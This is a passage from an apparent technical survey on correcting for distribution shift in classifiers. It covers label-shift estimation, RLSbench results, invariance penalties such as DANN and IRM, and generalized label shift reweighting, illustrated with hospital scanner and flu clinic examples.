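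| 100 points | 50% | 10.7 | 14.7 | 20.0 |
| 100 points | 75% | 23.1 | 22.5 | 23.6 |

When the product mix changed moderately, EM raised the error by about one point if the share of positive reviews had stayed the same and lowered it by about six points if the share had risen. EM is therefore worth using in this case if a user thinks a change in class frequency is at all likely. But when the classifier was trained only on electronics reviews and the sample contained only book reviews, EM nearly doubled the error if the positive share was unchanged and did not help if it had risen to 75%.

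When the positive share instead fell to 25%, plain counting was off by 2.9 points and EM by 13.3. Counting was probably more accurate because two errors cancelled out. It tends to overestimate a class that has become rarer, while a classifier trained on electronics seems to miss many positive book reviews. González and colleagues saw a similar effect in another experiment, where they changed the positive share by adding or removing positive reviews of only one product category. The adjusted estimates became less accurate than under label shift, and plain counting became more accurate. They conclude that adjustment "can become detrimental" when p(x|y) changes.

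### RLSbench

These experiments measured errors in the estimated frequencies. *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) studied the accuracy of the resulting classifiers on a much larger scale. Its 14 datasets of images, text and tables provide 56 pairs of source and target. In each pair, p(x|y) differs for a natural reason, such as the source containing photographs and the target sketches, or the two containing tissue images from different hospitals.

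They added changes in class frequency to these differences by resampling the target at four levels of severity, and they also kept a version with the original frequencies. With two random draws for each of the five settings, this made 560 pairs. By their formula, if a target had ten equally common classes, resampling would raise the chance that two random examples share a class from 10% to about 18% at the mildest level and 70% at the most severe.

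Garg and colleagues compared the uncorrected model with 13 popular adaptation methods, which fall into three groups:

- Alignment methods use an invariance penalty to make the model's internal features similar in source and target.
- Self-training methods treat the model's own predictions on target inputs as labels and train on them.
- Test-time methods adjust a few parts of a finished model, such as the averages it uses to normalise its features, to suit the target inputs.

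They chose all settings using source data, as a user without target labels would have to.

When class frequencies had changed little or not at all, the adaptation methods often beat the uncorrected model. When the change was most severe, most of them did worse than the uncorrected model. The only exception on images was Noisy Student, a self-training method. On text, the alignment method DANN did badly, but some others did better. Most of the 13 methods don't account for changes in class frequencies, so their failures mainly show the danger of ignoring a large change. But the three methods designed for such changes also often did worse than the uncorrected model when the change was severe. Two of these three are reweighted versions of alignment methods, and they did better than the originals.

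Garg and colleagues then added two steps that work with almost any adaptation method. During training, they resampled the source so that all classes were equally common, and did the same for the target using the model's predicted labels. After training, they estimated the target class frequencies and multiplied the model's probabilities by them. They used standard label-shift estimators, although they knew that label shift did not hold.

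Resampling and reweighting together often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points when class frequencies changed a lot, but altered it by less than half a point when frequencies had not changed. Part of the gain came from resampling, but reweighting alone also helped every adaptation method on images when the frequency change was large. On text, the best approach was an otherwise uncorrected model with prior reweighting, which is the benchmark's most direct evidence that an approximate correction can help.

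When class frequencies had changed little or not at all, reweighting slightly reduced accuracy for Noisy Student and two test-time methods on images. It did not harm these methods on datasets where p(x|y) had changed relatively mildly, such as tumour images from different hospitals. This is what the formula for the scanner predicts. The change in p(x|y) introduces an error into the estimated frequencies, and if the true frequencies are unchanged, reweighting has no benefit to offset that error.

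RLSbench is good evidence about large changes in class frequency, but it may overstate how well the correction works. Garg and colleagues resampled the target at random within each class, so the new frequencies had no connection to the change in p(x|y). In real populations, the two often change together. Garg and colleagues cite COVID-19, when the share of positive tests changed at the same time as treatment, the ages of those infected and the virus itself. They also warn that success on any benchmark may not carry over to a particular application.

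### When the frequency change outweighs the error

The experiments and the scanner example agree once the size of the true frequency change is taken into account. Suppose prevalence also changes when the first scanner arrives, and the hospital corrects for label shift using the old error rates:

| True prevalence | Estimated prevalence | Error, uncorrected | Error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 20% | 20% |
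| 20% (unchanged) | 31% | 20% | 22% |
| 30% | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| 40% | 49% | 20% | 18% |
| 60% | 66% | 20% | 14% |

The estimated prevalence is too high in every row, but the correction reduces the error once true prevalence exceeds 30%. At 30%, the estimate is 10 points too high, and the 20% that the uncorrected model assumes is 10 points too low. Above 30%, the estimate is closer to the truth. The severe settings in RLSbench resemble the bottom rows of the table, and those with little change in class frequency resemble the second row.

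The hospital cannot tell from its flagged share which row it is in, but a few labels would help. Suppose the flagged share is 32% and the hospital scans 100 people known to be healthy, of whom the detector flags 20. If sensitivity is still 80%, the estimated prevalence becomes (0.32 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 20%, with a standard error of about 5 points, counting only the uncertainty in the new false-positive rate.

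Both class ratios are then 1, so prior reweighting does not change the detector. This avoids the extra false alarms, but because of the new scanner, the detector still gives patients in the high group a 67% chance of disease when the true figure is 50%. To recalibrate the detector's probabilities, the hospital needs labelled patients from the new scanner, including some who are ill.

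## When invariance penalties make a model worse

The hospital could train a detector to ignore the new scanner's shadows instead of correcting for them. An invariance penalty on the model's internal features z is meant to do this. But features can be similar across domains in several ways, and a penalty that enforces the wrong kind of similarity removes information the model needs.

### Three demands on the features

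Most invariance penalties enforce one of three demands:

- The features have the same distribution in every domain, so p(z) is equal.
- The features have the same distribution within each class, so p(z|y) is equal.
- One predictor built on the features is the best possible in every domain. For a classifier with the usual losses, this means that p(y|z) is equal. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed this demand, and the method has the same name, or IRM for short.

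The other two demands, unlike the first, involve labels, so the user has to either compare several labelled source domains or fill in the missing target labels with the model's own predictions.

If the scanner's shadow falls on ill and healthy patients alike and nothing else has changed, a detector that ignores it satisfies all three demands. In the clinic that predicts flu from coughing, the demands conflict:

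| | P(cough) | P(cough\|flu) | P(flu\|cough) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 26% | 80% | 31% |
| Outbreak (label shift) | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| New booking rules (covariate shift) | 50% | 92% | 31% |

A penalty on p(z) would discourage the model from using coughs in both cases, because the cough rate has changed. A penalty on p(z|y) would allow coughs in the outbreak but not under the new booking rules, and a penalty on p(y|z) would do the reverse. Penalizing p(z) therefore suits shifts in which a feature unrelated to the label changes and class frequencies stay fixed. Penalizing p(z|y) suits label shift, and penalizing p(y|z) suits covariate shift. Arjovsky and colleagues describe a case like the booking rules, in which only p(x) changes and matching p(z|y) discards every useful feature.

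A model that satisfies the right invariance requirement may still perform poorly. In the outbreak, coughing is as common within each class as it was before, yet the clinic's unchanged rule misses every case of flu until the clinic reweights by class frequency. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) also warns that a change in class frequencies alone can substantially reduce performance, even if the features are invariant.

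### Why equal feature distributions fail under label shift

Suppose half of the source patients are ill and a tenth of the target patients are. A penalty has made the distribution of the representation, p(z), identical in the two populations. If the model makes no errors on the source patients, it flags half of them as ill. Because its predictions depend only on z, it also flags half of the target patients. Since only 10% of the target patients are ill, at least 40% of them are healthy but flagged as ill.

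If the original inputs perfectly separate ill patients from healthy ones and p(x|y) has not changed, the source model is just as accurate in the target without correction, and might make no errors. But to make the feature distributions equal, training has to give at least 400 of every 900 healthy target patients the features of ill ones.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove a general version for two classes. They measure differences with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, D_JS, which is the average KL divergence of two distributions from their midpoint. With logarithms to base 2, it lies between 0 and 1. If the class frequencies differ at least as much as the features do, then

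source error + target error ≥ ½ · [√D_JS(p_s(y), p_t(y)) − √D_JS(p_s(z), p_t(z))]²

The proof treats the square root of D_JS as a distance and has three steps:

1. Applying the same classifier to both sets of features cannot move them further apart, so the predicted labels in source and target differ by no more than the features do.
2. Within each domain, the distance between the predicted and true class frequencies is at most the square root of the error rate.
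3. The distance between the true class frequencies is at most the sum of these three distances, and rearranging gives the bound.

*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extends the bound to any number of classes and to a popular variant that aligns the features combined with the model's predictions. If the features are perfectly aligned and the source error is zero, the target error is at least half the divergence between the source and target class frequencies.

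In the example, that divergence is about 0.147, so the bound guarantees only that the target error is at least 7%, whereas counting gave 40%. The counting argument also works with more classes. Under perfect alignment, the two errors must add up to at least half the sum of the absolute differences in class frequency, which is always at least twice the Jensen–Shannon bound. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound may not be the tightest, so a small value gives a user no reassurance.

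Both bounds apply to the sum of the source and target errors, so a model could satisfy them by making its mistakes in the source. For example, it could flag 10% of patients in both the source and the target, miss most of the ill source patients and be right about every target patient. But training also minimises the source loss, so the mistakes tend to occur in the target instead, where they can't be detected because there are no labels.

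### Alignment can pair the wrong classes

Equal class frequencies do not make alignment safe. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which the input is a single number. Source inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 0, and those above −0.5 are positive. Target inputs are spread evenly from 1 to 2, and those below 1.5 are positive. A rule that labels everything between −0.5 and 1.5 positive makes no errors in either domain.

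Now let the features be x + 1 for source inputs and x − 1 for target inputs. Both sets of features are then uniform between 0 and 1, so they align perfectly. But the positives are in the upper half of that range for the source and the lower half for the target. Any classifier that labels a feature value correctly in one domain therefore labels it incorrectly in the other, so a perfect source model misclassifies the entire target. Half of each domain is positive, so the lower bound is zero and does not reveal the failure.

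Covariate shift held for the original inputs but not for the features. Zhao and colleagues also prove that the target error is at most the source error, plus a distance between the two feature distributions, plus the average difference between p_s(y|z) and p_t(y|z). Training reduces the first two terms, but in this example it raises the third from zero to its maximum. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) makes a similar argument and describes the added error as unobservable. A user with only source labels and target inputs would see no source error and perfectly aligned features.

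### How domain-adversarial training degrades

The best-known way to align p(z) is the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN). A second network, the discriminator, learns to predict from z whether an input came from the source or the target. The layers that compute z learn to make the discriminator fail while keeping the source classifier accurate.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues tested DANN on standard image datasets, including handwritten digits and VisDA, where the source images are synthetic and the target images are real. They then increased the difference in class frequencies by keeping only 30% of the source images from the first half of the classes. The average target accuracies over five runs were:

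| Dataset | No adaptation | DANN |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, original | 77.2% | 93.2% |
| Digits, subsampled source | 75.7% | 83.2% |
| VisDA, original | 48.4% | 61.9% |
| VisDA, subsampled source | 49.0% | 52.9% |

Subsampling hardly affected the models without adaptation, but it cut DANN's advantage over them from 16 points to under 8 on digits and from 13 to 4 on VisDA. On a subsampled version of Office-Home, a dataset of everyday objects, the advantage was only half a point. The results without subsampling are a good argument for alignment when class frequencies are similar, since few other methods gain as much without target labels.

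These figures overstate how well DANN would do in practice, because each is the best test accuracy at any stage of training, and a user would need target labels to know when to stop. On the subsampled digits, DANN's accuracy began to fall after a few passes through the data. Zhao and colleagues saw the same pattern on four tasks with digit datasets whose class frequencies differed naturally. Target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually declined, while source accuracy kept improving.

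Tachet des Combes and colleagues found that classes over-represented in the target had collapsed onto under-represented ones. The difference in class proportions explains this. If the ten digits were equally common before subsampling, each thinned digit makes up 4.6% of the subsampled source and each of the others 15.4%, while every digit makes up 10% of the target. Fewer than half of a thinned digit's target images can therefore be given the features that the source model associates with that digit, and the penalty moves the rest towards digits that are more common in the source. With perfect alignment and no source error, the model would misclassify at least 27% of the target. DANN's lowest error on the subsampled digits was 17%, so the alignment must still have been incomplete at that point.

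In *Robust Domain Adaptation*, Bouvier, Very and colleagues (2020) measured accuracy at the end of training on Office-31, which contains pictures of 31 kinds of object from Amazon, a webcam and a digital camera. They averaged accuracy over the six source-target pairs. In a second version, they duplicated the source images of about half the classes five times.

| Source | No adaptation | DANN |
|---|---|---|
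| Original | 76.1% | 82.2% |
| Half the classes duplicated | 78.3% | 67.8% |

In the second version, the user would have done more than 10 points better without the penalty. The duplication had not hurt the uncorrected model at all, so the alignment probably caused the loss.

Bouvier and colleagues also trained DANN on the MNIST digits and tested it on the USPS digits. Its accuracy fell from 91% with all the source images to 35% when they kept only a twentieth of the images of digits 0 to 5. A reweighted version of the method reached 72% with the same reduced set, so having fewer examples can explain only part of the drop. This fits the RLSbench results for severe changes in class frequency.

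### The right penalty depends on how the data arose

Matching features within each class avoids this problem but can fail for a different reason. In *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022) study unstable features such as colour or lighting and ask which independence conditions the true causes of the label satisfy. A penalty that enforces one of those conditions is correct because it gives the model no reason to discard the causes.

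Suppose a hospital uses a portable machine to scan 90% of ill patients, who are too weak to move, and 10% of healthy patients. If 20% of all patients are ill, then 69% of those scanned on the portable machine are ill, compared with 3% on the fixed one. The portable machine leaves a mark on its images, and the hospital doesn't want its detector to rely on that mark. If the hospital makes the features have the same distribution on both machines, the detector will flag the same share of patients on each. By the counting argument, its error rates on the two machines must add up to at least 67 percentage points. Matching the features separately for ill and healthy patients removes the mark without forcing these errors.

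Suppose another hospital wants to predict from a scan which patients will return within a month. Half of its patients have severe lung damage and, independently, half are poor. A patient returns if either is true. Poor patients attend a branch with an old machine, which also leaves a mark on the scan, and the rest are scanned on a new one. Severe damage is equally common on both machines, so making the features look alike overall is harmless. But among patients who return, half of those from the old machine have severe damage, compared with all of those from the new one, because richer patients return only if they have severe damage. A penalty that makes the features look alike within each class would therefore discourage the model from using lung damage, which it should detect.

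Kaur and colleagues prove which comparison is correct for each way that an unstable feature can be related to the label:

| Relation of the unstable feature to the label | Match features overall | Match features within each class |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Correct | Correct |
| The label causes it (portable machine) | Wrong | Correct |
| They share a cause (poverty) | Correct | Wrong |
| Data collection selected on both | Wrong | Correct |

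No single condition is valid in every case, so any method with a fixed penalty will fail on some datasets. In simulations of the last three cases, Kaur and colleagues found that matching within classes worked better when the label caused the unstable feature or when selection linked the two, and matching overall worked better when the label and feature shared a cause.

The table assumes that the stable features cause the label. If the label causes them, as when a disease produces symptoms, matching within each class is correct in all four cases. Also, if the stable features are distributed differently between domains, the user should make each comparison within a single domain.

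Data can show whether an unstable feature is related to the label, but in general they cannot show which of the last three explanations is true. For that, the user has to know something about how the hospital assigned its machines or selected its records. Even the correct penalty can fail, because it cannot remove the influence of an unstable feature that nobody recorded.

### The small NORB experiment

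Kaur and colleagues tested this theory on small NORB, a collection of photographs of toys in five categories. They made the lighting depend on the category, with a correlation of 0.90 in one training domain and 0.95 in the other, and removed the correlation from the test domain. Lighting was therefore an unstable feature caused by the label. The two training domains also contained different toys, so the correct penalty compares lighting conditions within each category and domain.

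| Features matched across lighting conditions | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 65.5% |
| Overall | 72.7% |
| Within each domain | 76.2% |
| Within each class | 79.7% |
| Within each class and domain (correct) | 85.4% |

All the incorrect penalties did better than no penalty here, but Kaur and colleagues had tuned the strength of these penalties on data with the same distribution as the test domain. When they increased the weight λ from 1 to 100, accuracy with the penalty applied only within each domain dropped below 40%, far worse than with no penalty. Accuracy with the correct penalty held steady. They repeated the comparison with different correlations between lighting and category and got consistent results.

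A mild penalty of the wrong kind may therefore help by weakening the model's reliance on lighting before it removes much information about the toys. Without target labels, a user cannot tell how strong the penalty can be before it stops helping. Tuning its strength on source data doesn't solve this, because relying on lighting improves accuracy there.

The correct penalty also requires a record of the lighting in each training image, so it is unfair to compare its 85.4% directly with the 66.7% scored by the best standard method that receives only domain labels. Comparing the penalties with each other is fair because they all used the same lighting records.

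### Where invariant risk minimization falls short

IRM is designed to find the stable features without a record of the unstable ones. Arjovsky and colleagues motivate it with a chain in which x₁ causes y and y causes x₂. In each domain, y is x₁ plus noise, and x₂ is y plus noise with a variance of 1. If the noise in y has a variance of 10 in one domain and 20 in another, the best regression on both inputs gives x₂ a coefficient of 0.91 in the first and 0.95 in the second. A model that relies this heavily on x₂ will fail wherever something other than y determines x₂. The best regression on x₁ alone has a coefficient of 1 in both domains. But the spread of x₁ also differs between the domains, so a penalty on differences in p(z) would reject x₁, the one stable feature.

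Requiring a single predictor to be optimal in every domain is hard to do exactly, so the practical version minimises

Σ_e [ L_e(f) + λ · (dL_e(w·f)/dw at w = 1)² ]

where L_e is the loss in training domain e and f is the model. The number w scales all the model's outputs up or down. If a small change in scale would reduce the loss in some domain, the model is not optimal there, and the penalty is positive.

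In tests by Kaur and colleagues, IRM clearly helped only when the digits' colour changed its relation to the label:

| What shifts | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Digits: colour | 30.9% | 50.0% |
| Digits: rotation | 61.9% | 61.2% |
| Digits: colour and rotation | 25.2% | 39.6% |
| Toys: lighting | 65.5% | 66.7% |
| Toys: camera angle | 78.6% | 75.7% |
| Toys: lighting and camera angle | 64.0% | 61.7% |
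| Birds: background (accuracy in the worst group) | 66.0% | 61.2% |

The digit tasks have two classes, so even the 50% accuracy is no better than guessing. A model that used only the digits' shapes could have reached 75%, the limit set by random errors in the labels. The losses in the other rows are modest, and the difference for birds is within the margin of error. IRM did little harm in these tests, but it rarely provided the stability it was designed for.

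Theory shows that, under label shift, IRM rejects useful features, as it would reject coughs in the outbreak, unless they determine the label with certainty. IRM can also fail with simple models. If y is the square of x, and the spread of x differs between domains, the only invariant linear rule ignores x, although x determines y exactly. For such models, Arjovsky and colleagues advise reducing the penalty and falling back on ordinary training.

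IRM also needs enough variety among its training domains. Two domains can be enough to discard an unstable feature, but the guarantee that Arjovsky and colleagues prove for linear models requires more than d − r + d/r domains, where d is the number of inputs and r is the number of dimensions that the features keep. With 100 inputs and 50 dimensions kept, that is more than 52 domains, and few hospitals have labelled data from that many sites.

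An invariant model is not always the best one for the user's target. *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?* (Koyama and Yamaguchi, 2020) gives a condition under which an invariant model has the lowest possible error in the worst domain that could occur. Roughly, every possible domain must have a modified version, also possible, in which the non-invariant features add no information. For animal photographs, this could be the same animal in front of a blank screen. If every photograph will show an animal in its natural habitat, the background is informative and a model should use it. If the possible domains include complete darkness, even the animal's appearance is no longer a stable predictor.

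The coloured digits show how ignoring a feature can reduce accuracy. In the two training domains, colour agreed with the label 90% and 80% of the time. A model that follows colour is right whenever colour agrees with the label, and one that follows shape is right 75% of the time. Ignoring colour therefore improves accuracy only if agreement in the target domain is below 75%. Agreement in the test domain was 10%, which makes invariance look essential. In a target domain with 85% agreement, similar to the training domains, the invariant model would have been 10 points less accurate than the one that follows colour.

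### When correlations and conditions change together

Researchers distinguish two kinds of shift that invariance methods face. In a correlation shift, an unstable feature changes its relation to the label, as colour did. In a diversity shift, new or previously rare conditions become common, such as digits at an unfamiliar angle. When Kaur and colleagues combined both shifts in a test on digits, every existing method they tested scored below 50%, and their own method, with the correct penalties, reached only 54%. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) describes shifts in several components at once as the most realistic category and difficult to address with a single strategy.

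Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning under Mixed Shifts*, give one reason IRM struggles with this combination. Its penalty uses the average loss in each domain, which common examples dominate. If an unstable feature agrees with the label in 99.9% of a domain's examples, the 0.1% that show the feature can mislead barely affect the average. Their method learns to give more weight to difficult examples within each domain, and uses the same weights in the prediction loss and the invariance penalty.

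They tested this on artificial data with a stable feature that agreed with the label 80% of the time. In the hardest version, the unstable feature agreed with the label 99.9% and 90% of the time in the two training domains, but 20% and 0.1% of the time in the test domains. The features were also much noisier in the test domains. Using the weights only in the prediction loss gave 60.5% accuracy in the worst group, averaged over three runs. Using them in the penalty as well gave 68.4%. Easier versions showed smaller improvements of 5.5 and 3.2 points.

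On real data, the gains over the closest earlier methods were mostly small. With known domains, worst-group accuracy rose from 72.8% to 73.6% on face photographs and from 81.1% to 81.3% on census records. In a separate set of five runs on the hardest artificial data, worst-domain accuracy averaged 42%, with a standard deviation of 22 points. The method still had higher test accuracy than two competing methods in every run, but a user with one dataset could not rely on getting a good result.

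*Beyond Invariance* (2026) questions whether a model should suppress everything that varies between domains. It proposes deciding whether to suppress each shifted factor based on how much the factor affects the prediction and how stable that effect is across domains. For the coloured digits, this would mean keeping colour only where its relation to the label is reliable. A user would still need evidence about the target to know whether that relation is reliable there.

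## Generalized label shift as a repair for alignment methods

A penalty that makes p(z) equal in source and target forces errors when class frequencies differ, as the lower bound in the previous section implies. Matching p(z|y) would avoid this, but the user has no labels for sorting the target data by class. In 2020, Tachet des Combes and colleagues proposed estimating how the class frequencies have changed, reweighting the source accordingly, and aligning the target with the reweighted source. The method relies on an assumption they call generalized label shift (GLS).

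### Label shift in the features

A representation z = g(x) satisfies GLS if

p_s(z|y) = p_t(z|y) for every class y

If g leaves the input unchanged, GLS is ordinary label shift. GLS is a weaker assumption because g can discard differences between the domains within each class. For example, label shift cannot hold between computer-generated images and real photographs, since the two sets have no images in common, but a network might compute the same features for a rendered bus and a photographed one. For handwritten digits from two collections, the features might be the digits' contours, which the network could extract differently for each collection.

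Some representation always satisfies GLS, because g can give every input the same value. That representation is useless for prediction, so the assumption only helps if z also predicts the label well. If the input fully determines the label, the correct label is also a representation that satisfies GLS, whatever the class frequencies are. But its p(z) would not be equal across domains with different class frequencies, because a perfect detector flags a larger share of patients where more of them are ill.

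### A bound from the worst class

Under GLS, any classifier built on z makes the same mistakes at the same rates within each class in both populations. Its overall error is the average of its class error rates, weighted by how common the classes are. A change in class frequencies changes this average but cannot push it above the highest class error rate. Adding the source and target errors gives the guarantee that Tachet des Combes and colleagues state:

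source error + target error ≤ 2 · (highest class error rate in the source)

The user can estimate the right-hand side from source labels alone. In the flu outbreak, coughing itself satisfies GLS. Diagnosing flu in everyone who coughs is wrong for 20% of patients with flu and 20% of those without it, so the error is 20% at any prevalence. The unchanged rule has a source error of only 10%, but it misses every case of flu, so the bound gives no guarantee for it.

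A second bound covers representations that satisfy GLS only approximately. With k classes, the source and target errors differ by at most

(sum of the absolute changes in class frequency) · (highest class error rate in the source) + 2(k − 1) · Δ

where Δ is the largest change in the rate at which the classifier mistakes one class for another. When the hospital's new scanner raised the detector's false positive rate from 10% to 20%, Δ was 0.10 and prevalence stayed the same, so the bound allows the error to change by up to 20 percentage points. It actually rose by 8.

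### Aligning with a reweighted source

If z satisfies GLS, the target's features are a mixture of the source classes in new proportions:

p_t(z) = Σ_y w(y) · p_s(z, y)

The user can directly observe every part of this equation except the class ratios w(y). In the earlier example, half of the source patients and a tenth of the target patients are ill, so the ratios are 0.2 for ill and 1.8 for healthy. After reweighting, 10% of the source patients are ill, as in the target, and the features of the two groups can match without the error of at least 40% that ordinary alignment causes.

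GLS also means that the confusion-matrix equation μ = C w holds for a classifier built on z, so the same training run can estimate the ratios and use them:

1. Set all class ratios to 1.
2. Train the network for one pass through the data. The alignment penalty compares the target's features with source features weighted by the current ratios, and the classification loss gives every class the same total weight.
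3. During the pass, average the predicted probabilities over the source for each true class, which gives C, and over the target, which gives μ.
4. Find the ratios that minimise ‖μ − C w‖², with no ratio negative and the implied target frequencies adding up to one.
5. Average these ratios with the previous ones and return to step 2.

Step 4 avoids inverting C, which is unstable in small samples. The extra computation is negligible, and a user can add the weights to many existing alignment methods. Tachet des Combes and colleagues added them to DANN, CDAN and JAN. CDAN gives its discriminator the features combined with the model's predictions, and JAN compares features using kernels. One weakness is that step 3 computes C on the training data instead of held-out data.

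### Perfect alignment with the wrong classes

GLS implies the mixture equation, but the converse does not always hold. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that it holds if the classes form separate clusters, meaning that the feature space divides into one region per class and each region contains all the examples of its class from both source and target. Matching the populations region by region then also matches them class by class. An approximate version of the theorem replaces the cluster condition with low error in both populations. Both conditions depend on target labels, so the user can check each one only on the source.

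Without that condition, training can succeed by every visible measure and still match the wrong patients. Three possible outcomes for the hospital are:

| Outcome | Ratios (ill, healthy) | Target patients flagged | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct match | 0.2, 1.8 | 10% | 0% |
| Ratios stay at 1 | 1, 1 | 50% | at least 40% |
| Classes swapped | 1.8, 0.2 | 90% | 100% |

In every row, the detector makes no errors on the source, and the target's features match the reweighted source exactly. Re-estimating the ratios doesn't reveal the mistake either. With no source errors, the estimated ratio for illness is the share of target patients flagged divided by the share of source patients who are ill. In the last row that is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, the value already in use. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that, once the source error is zero and the alignment is perfect, re-estimation returns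 whatever ratios are already in use. The algorithm starts with ratios of 1, so it could stay in the second row if the features aligned before the ratios changed.

A hospital that knew the true prevalence from another source could rule out the last two rows, but not every wrong match. For example, the detector might flag 10% of target patients, all of them healthy, and miss everyone who is ill, which would give an error of 20%.

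The algorithm needs the ratios to find features that satisfy GLS, but its estimate of the ratios is valid only if the features already satisfy GLS. Tachet des Combes and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees GLS at any point in training. However, they show that if there are no errors on the source data, and the predicted share of each class lies between its true share and the share implied by the current ratios, then the new estimate is at least as close to the truth as the current ratios. In their experiments, most classes met this condition on shares, but some did not early in training.

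A bound from Bouvier and colleagues separates what the user can see from what the user cannot. For a squared loss,

target error ≤ weighted source error + 6 · invariance error + 2 · transferability error + noise

The invariance error measures how far the weighted source features remain from the target features. The transferability error measures whether matched features have the same labels. The first two terms are zero in every row of the table, and the last two depend on target labels. Bouvier and colleagues use the model's own predictions in place of those labels. In the third row, these predictions would agree perfectly with the source labels, so using them would not reveal the swap.

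### Results on image benchmarks

To reach the swapped solution, a network must give photographs of one object the features of another. Networks tend to give similar images similar features, so a complete swap is unlikely when source and target images of the same class still resemble each other. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how often training finds a good match.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues created 100 tasks from the MNIST and USPS digits by keeping a random share of each digit's images, between 10% and 100%, in either the source or the target. The reweighted version of DANN was more accurate than the original on all 100 tasks, by 6.55 percentage points on average, and the gain grew with the difference in class frequencies between source and target. Reweighting CDAN helped on 94 tasks, by 2.25 points on average. The gain may be smaller because CDAN uses predictions, which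 already encourages it to match features within classes.

They also tested the method on the thinned datasets from the previous section:

| Thinned dataset | No adaptation | DANN | Reweighted DANN | Reweighted DANN, true ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 75.7% | 83.2% | 92.5% | 94.5% |
| VisDA | 49.0% | 52.9% | 60.2% | 62.1% |
| Office-31 | 75.7% | 76.2% | 82.6% | 84.4% |
| Office-Home | 51.3% | 51.8% | 57.6% | 60.9% |

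Reweighting recovered most of what DANN had lost through thinning. It also raised average scores on the full datasets by 1.2 to 2.7 points.

To find out which weighted loss produced the gain, they added the two separately on the thinned digits, using the true ratios. Balancing the classification loss raised DANN's accuracy from 83.2% to 84.5%, while weighting the alignment loss raised it to 94.4%. The two together gave 94.5%, so nearly all of the improvement came from weighting the alignment loss. In CDAN, both losses contributed. Balancing raised accuracy from 88.2% to 91.0%, weighted alignment raised it to 93.2%, and the two together gave 94.8%.

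Reweighting with estimated ratios can also reduce accuracy. On the full Office-31 dataset, reweighted JAN was less accurate than ordinary JAN in all five runs from Amazon pictures to webcam pictures, by an average of 0.8 points, and in all five runs in the other direction, by an average of 1.4 points. With the true ratios, it beat ordinary JAN in all ten runs, so errors in the estimates probably caused the losses. The two domains have similar class frequencies, so reweighting had little to correct.

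In one task, with thinned USPS digits as the source and MNIST as the target, Tachet des Combes and colleagues compared the estimated ratios with the true ones. The distances between them were:

| Ratios | Distance from the true ratios |
|---|---|
| All set to 1 | 2.16 |
| Estimated from the unadapted model | 2.31 |
| Estimated from DANN | 1.15 |
| Estimated from reweighted DANN | 0.38 |

Using the unadapted model amounts to assuming ordinary label shift, and its estimate was slightly worse than assuming no change. Most of the error came from 4s, which were estimated to be 4.2 times as common in the target as in the source, when the true ratio was 2.2. The reweighted features came much closer to satisfying GLS than the original images did, although the model still confused some 7s with 9s and underestimated how common 7s were.

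The accuracies are again the best at any stage of training. Reporting them this way favours DANN on the thinned digits, because the reweighted version kept improving instead of declining. Thinning also removes images at random within each class, and RLSbench has the same limitation. Even so, reweighted alignment methods often did worse than the uncorrected model in RLSbench when class frequencies changed severely.

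### Matched features still need class ratios

Luo and Ren (2024), in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift*, prove that when class frequencies change, a representation z generally cannot make both p(z) and p(z|y) equal across populations without reweighting. With two classes, the only exception is a representation that has the same distribution in both classes and so carries no information about the label. A model trained with penalties for differences in both p(z) and p(z|y) therefore generally cannot satisfy both.

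They also prove that no representation can make p(z, y) equal across domains when class frequencies differ. This is almost true by definition, since changing the features doesn't change how many patients are ill. It matters in practice whenever classes overlap, because the best prediction for a given z then depends on the class frequencies.

The balanced classification loss ignores these frequencies. Suppose flu falls from 10% of patients to 5%, while coughing remains equally common within each class. A classifier trained with equal class weights gives a coughing patient a 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 80% chance of flu. It diagnoses flu in everyone who coughs and is wrong for 20% of patients. A classifier trained with the correct class ratios gives the same patient a 17% chance, never diagnoses flu and is wrong for 5% of patients. The balanced loss limits the damage from an unknown change in frequencies,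 but a user with good estimates of the ratios can do better.

Luo and Ren train the classifier on the source reweighted by w(y). If GLS holds and the ratios are correct, the reweighted source has the same p(z, y) as the target, so its average loss equals the target's. If not, and no single loss exceeds M, the two differ by at most

2M · [distance between the estimated and true target class frequencies + average distance between p_s(z|y) and p_t(z|y)]

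where the distances are total variation, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. With many classes, the second term is tighter than the corresponding term in the earlier bound. Its value is still unknown without target labels.

They conclude that correcting for GLS is necessary as well as sufficient. Their proof of necessity shows that if p(z|y) differs between the populations, p(y|z) must differ too, but it assumes that the class frequencies, after any reweighting, differ at least as much as the features do. Covariate shift generally violates this assumption. For example, under its new booking rules, the clinic could use its old probabilities uncorrected, even though coughing does not satisfy GLS.

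### Finding invariant features with several labelled sources

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation*, note that nobody knows how to find GLS features reliably with the algorithm above, and they rely instead on several labelled source domains. They define conditionally invariant components (CICs) as features whose distribution within each class is the same in every source domain and in the target, and they assume that some CICs are useful for prediction. CICs arise naturally when the label causes the inputs and the shift does not disturb some of those inputs.

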